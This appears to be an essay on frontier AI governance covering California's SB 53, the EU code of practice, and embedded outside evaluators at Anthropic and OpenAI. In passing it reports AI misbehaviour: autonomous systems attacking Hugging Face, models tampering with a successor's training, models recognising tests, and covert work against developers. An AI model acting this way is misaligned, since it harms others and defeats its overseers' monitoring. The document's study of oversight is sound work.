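| Limits | Describe the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk |
| Protections | Describe its safeguards, and how it protects unreleased models from theft |
| Evaluation | Describe how it assesses models, including its use of outside assessors |
| Response | Describe how it reviews risks and safeguards before deploying a model, with no duty to pause |
| Accountability | Describe its internal oversight, and publish any major change with reasons within 30 days |

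SB 53 imposes no duty to pause. This is the largest difference, because METR had made the pause central. The law also sets no minimum standard for the other parts. A company must explain its approach and follow it, and the state can fine it up to $1 million if it doesn't.

The second requirement is a transparency report for each new model. The law adopts an existing format by name. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer complies if it publishes the information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card". All frontier developers must report basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

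The law requires less than Mitchell and colleagues asked for when they proposed model cards, since it doesn't require separate results for different groups of people. But it is stricter about timing than industry practice had been. Developers must publish the report by the time they release the model, so a month's delay like xAI's with Grok 4 would now be a violation if the model was large enough to be covered.

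Besides requiring developers to publish documents, SB 53 requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It also bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers.

Critics have focused on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether a company follows its framework, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague agreement with them.

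### The European code

The European Union did something similar in July 2025 with its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act already imposed duties on companies that make such models, and the code gives them a recognised way to comply. Independent experts drafted it with comments from many organisations, including AI companies. Its transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model. Its safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most powerful models, calls for a safety framework and a report on each model, two formats that any frontier lab would have known.

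The EU sets a default threshold of 10²⁵ operations for these models, a tenth of California's, and has no revenue test. The code also goes further on outside scrutiny by calling for independent evaluators to test companies' most powerful models, with exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta had signed the Seoul commitments a year earlier, but breaking those had no legal consequences. Its refusal suggests that a company's voluntary promise is a poor predictor of whether it will accept the same commitment as a rule.

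### Did companies write rules to suit themselves?

Anthropic supported SB 53. It wrote to the committee that the bill "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar ones. It argued that a law would let labs compete on equal terms, when competition might otherwise tempt them to cut back on safety work and disclosure.

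A suspicious reader could take this letter as an admission of self-interest. A company that already publishes a framework and a long system card loses little when the law requires them, and any rival that doesn't must catch up. The bill's history supports part of this reading. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier version that would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety policies, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed the audits, which would have been a new check on leading labs, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They kept the requirement to publish documents that leading labs were already publishing.

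The charge that the law burdens rivals is weaker. Small developers don't have to publish frameworks, and trade groups objected to that exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which counts Google and Meta among its members, said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. They argued that the law should depend on a model's risk and not its developer's size, since a smaller company such as DeepSeek can build a powerful model. They also worried about trade secrets, called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations. If Google and Meta had seen the bill as a way to hurt competitors, their association probably wouldn't have resisted it. The law does burden large rivals that had disclosed little, but its purpose was to get them to disclose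 more.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reads SB 53 favourably, as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into accountability the state can enforce, while building the evidence for later laws. METR had hoped for something like this in 2023, when it called frameworks a testbed for regulation and said it did not want them to replace it. Several competing labs had written frameworks and issued system cards without falling behind, which gave lawmakers good reason to think others could do the same. SB 1047 would have required more than companies had tried, and it failed.

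The favourable reading probably better explains why California chose these formats, and the suspicious one why it went no further. Neither is evidence that the formats work. The law may even weaken the frameworks it adopted, because a company now risks a fine for breaking a precise promise but not for making a vague one. That gives its lawyers a reason to remove the precise promises.

### Evaluators move in

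Outside testers traditionally received a model shortly before its release and tested it from their own offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A misaligned model might do serious damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model in use. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

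Apollo's main example is an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. The problem arose early in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it. The incident is a good argument that testing only finished models misses some dangers, but it isn't evidence that evaluators inside the company would have caught them.

The attack alarmed the field, and the leading labs responded with promises. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported on 12 September that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company's safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators the same day. Anthropic's promise thus produced a matching one from its main competitor within hours, before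 anyone could have tested the idea.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days later, set out what such access should involve. It recommended that assessments run continuously, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and that they have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. It also argued that working on site can make deep access more secure. The next day, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI published its own list of four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is normal in computer security, where publishing a flaw too soon can help attackers, but here the company being assessed was also proposing the rules for its assessors.

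Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and to share conclusions with the public when it can't share the underlying information.

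Some evidence suggests that deeper access changes what evaluators conclude. METR's October 2026 review of part of an Anthropic risk report drew on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

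### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Of the four agreements, those with Apollo and Transluce have the fullest public terms.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| Question | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | How well do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating? |
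| Access | Selected models, training checkpoints and data, monitoring systems, and some researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, records of earlier runs, and safety documents |
| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information | One report; OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff may ask for more access as they work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder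 of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks these conversations matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Some limits are reasonable in a first trial, since an evaluator with an employee's access could leak trade secrets or give a thief a way to steal them. But Altman's pledge did not describe a limited trial. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of partners but concluded that the agreements did not meet the pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

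METR has a narrower task but more freedom to set its own priorities. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR and OpenAI have agreed only in outline on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

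Publication rules matter as much as access because the public sees only what evaluators can report. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. What Apollo learns in conversation is harder to publish. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

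The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. Outsiders can test a released model, but an embedded evaluator may be the only independent person to examine an internal one. Apollo also argues for embedding evaluators largely because of the risks of internal use. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will see the unredacted findings, but the public won't.

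These terms still give evaluators more freedom than OpenAI's earlier ones. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required written approval before any publication and made the contract's terms and the output of unreleased models confidential. As recently as June 2026, METR (2026) noted in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Under the new agreements, Transluce has editorial control of its report and can disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly essential to the agreement.

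### Who should pay?

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm rather than a non-profit. The two companies said in September 2026 that each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

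Accenture therefore has two reasons to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates. In its September announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that money from a common pool or from governments would be better, and said it was paying directly because neither source existed yet. That doesn't explain why it chose such a large customer. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

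In 2025, OpenAI's general policy was to offer all its outside assessors payment that never depended on the results, and some declined it. Transluce and its staff are taking no money for their work at OpenAI, which is covering only computing costs, equipment and office space. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access. OpenAI approves which Transluce employees take part, and Transluce hopes to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027. It could lose that opportunity by publishing a harsh report, even if nobody at OpenAI threatens this.

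Goodfire has a different conflict, because OpenAI has shown interest in buying it. Mowshowitz cites a report that Goodfire refused to sell to OpenAI for more than $5 billion. A company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI has reason to want OpenAI's good opinion, regardless of what it is paid for the assessment.

Evaluators have published unwelcome findings despite these pressures. Besides criticizing Anthropic's risk report, METR reported in November that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up model development, which NPR says alarmed people in the field. But such examples can't show how often evaluators soften their conclusions, because readers can't easily tell a softened report from one that found little wrong. Pooled funding would ease the pressure that comes from payment, but a company could still deny access to an evaluator it disliked. Full independence would require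 someone other than the company to choose the evaluator and guarantee its access.

### The White House Accord

The latest step towards a common rule is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Their pledges included working with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

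California removed its audit requirement in 2025, partly to satisfy the industry. Little more than a year later, six large companies accepted outside auditors although no law required them to. Alarming incidents, public concern and pressure from the White House are the more likely reasons, since auditing had not been shown to work in the meantime. However, Anthropic and OpenAI had made their own pledges more than two weeks before the Accord.

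A shared commitment can also be weaker than an individual one. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The Accord's promise to work with outside evaluators is much easier to keep than a promise of employee-like access. A company that meets the common standard may feel less pressure to do more.

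If the companies write the minimum standards, the standards will probably describe what the companies already do, as SB 53 largely did. A government body could require more, such as access to internal messages or the right to publish findings about unreleased models, but it would need staff who understand the labs well enough to know what to ask for. Many people with that knowledge work for the companies or for evaluators who depend on the companies for access.
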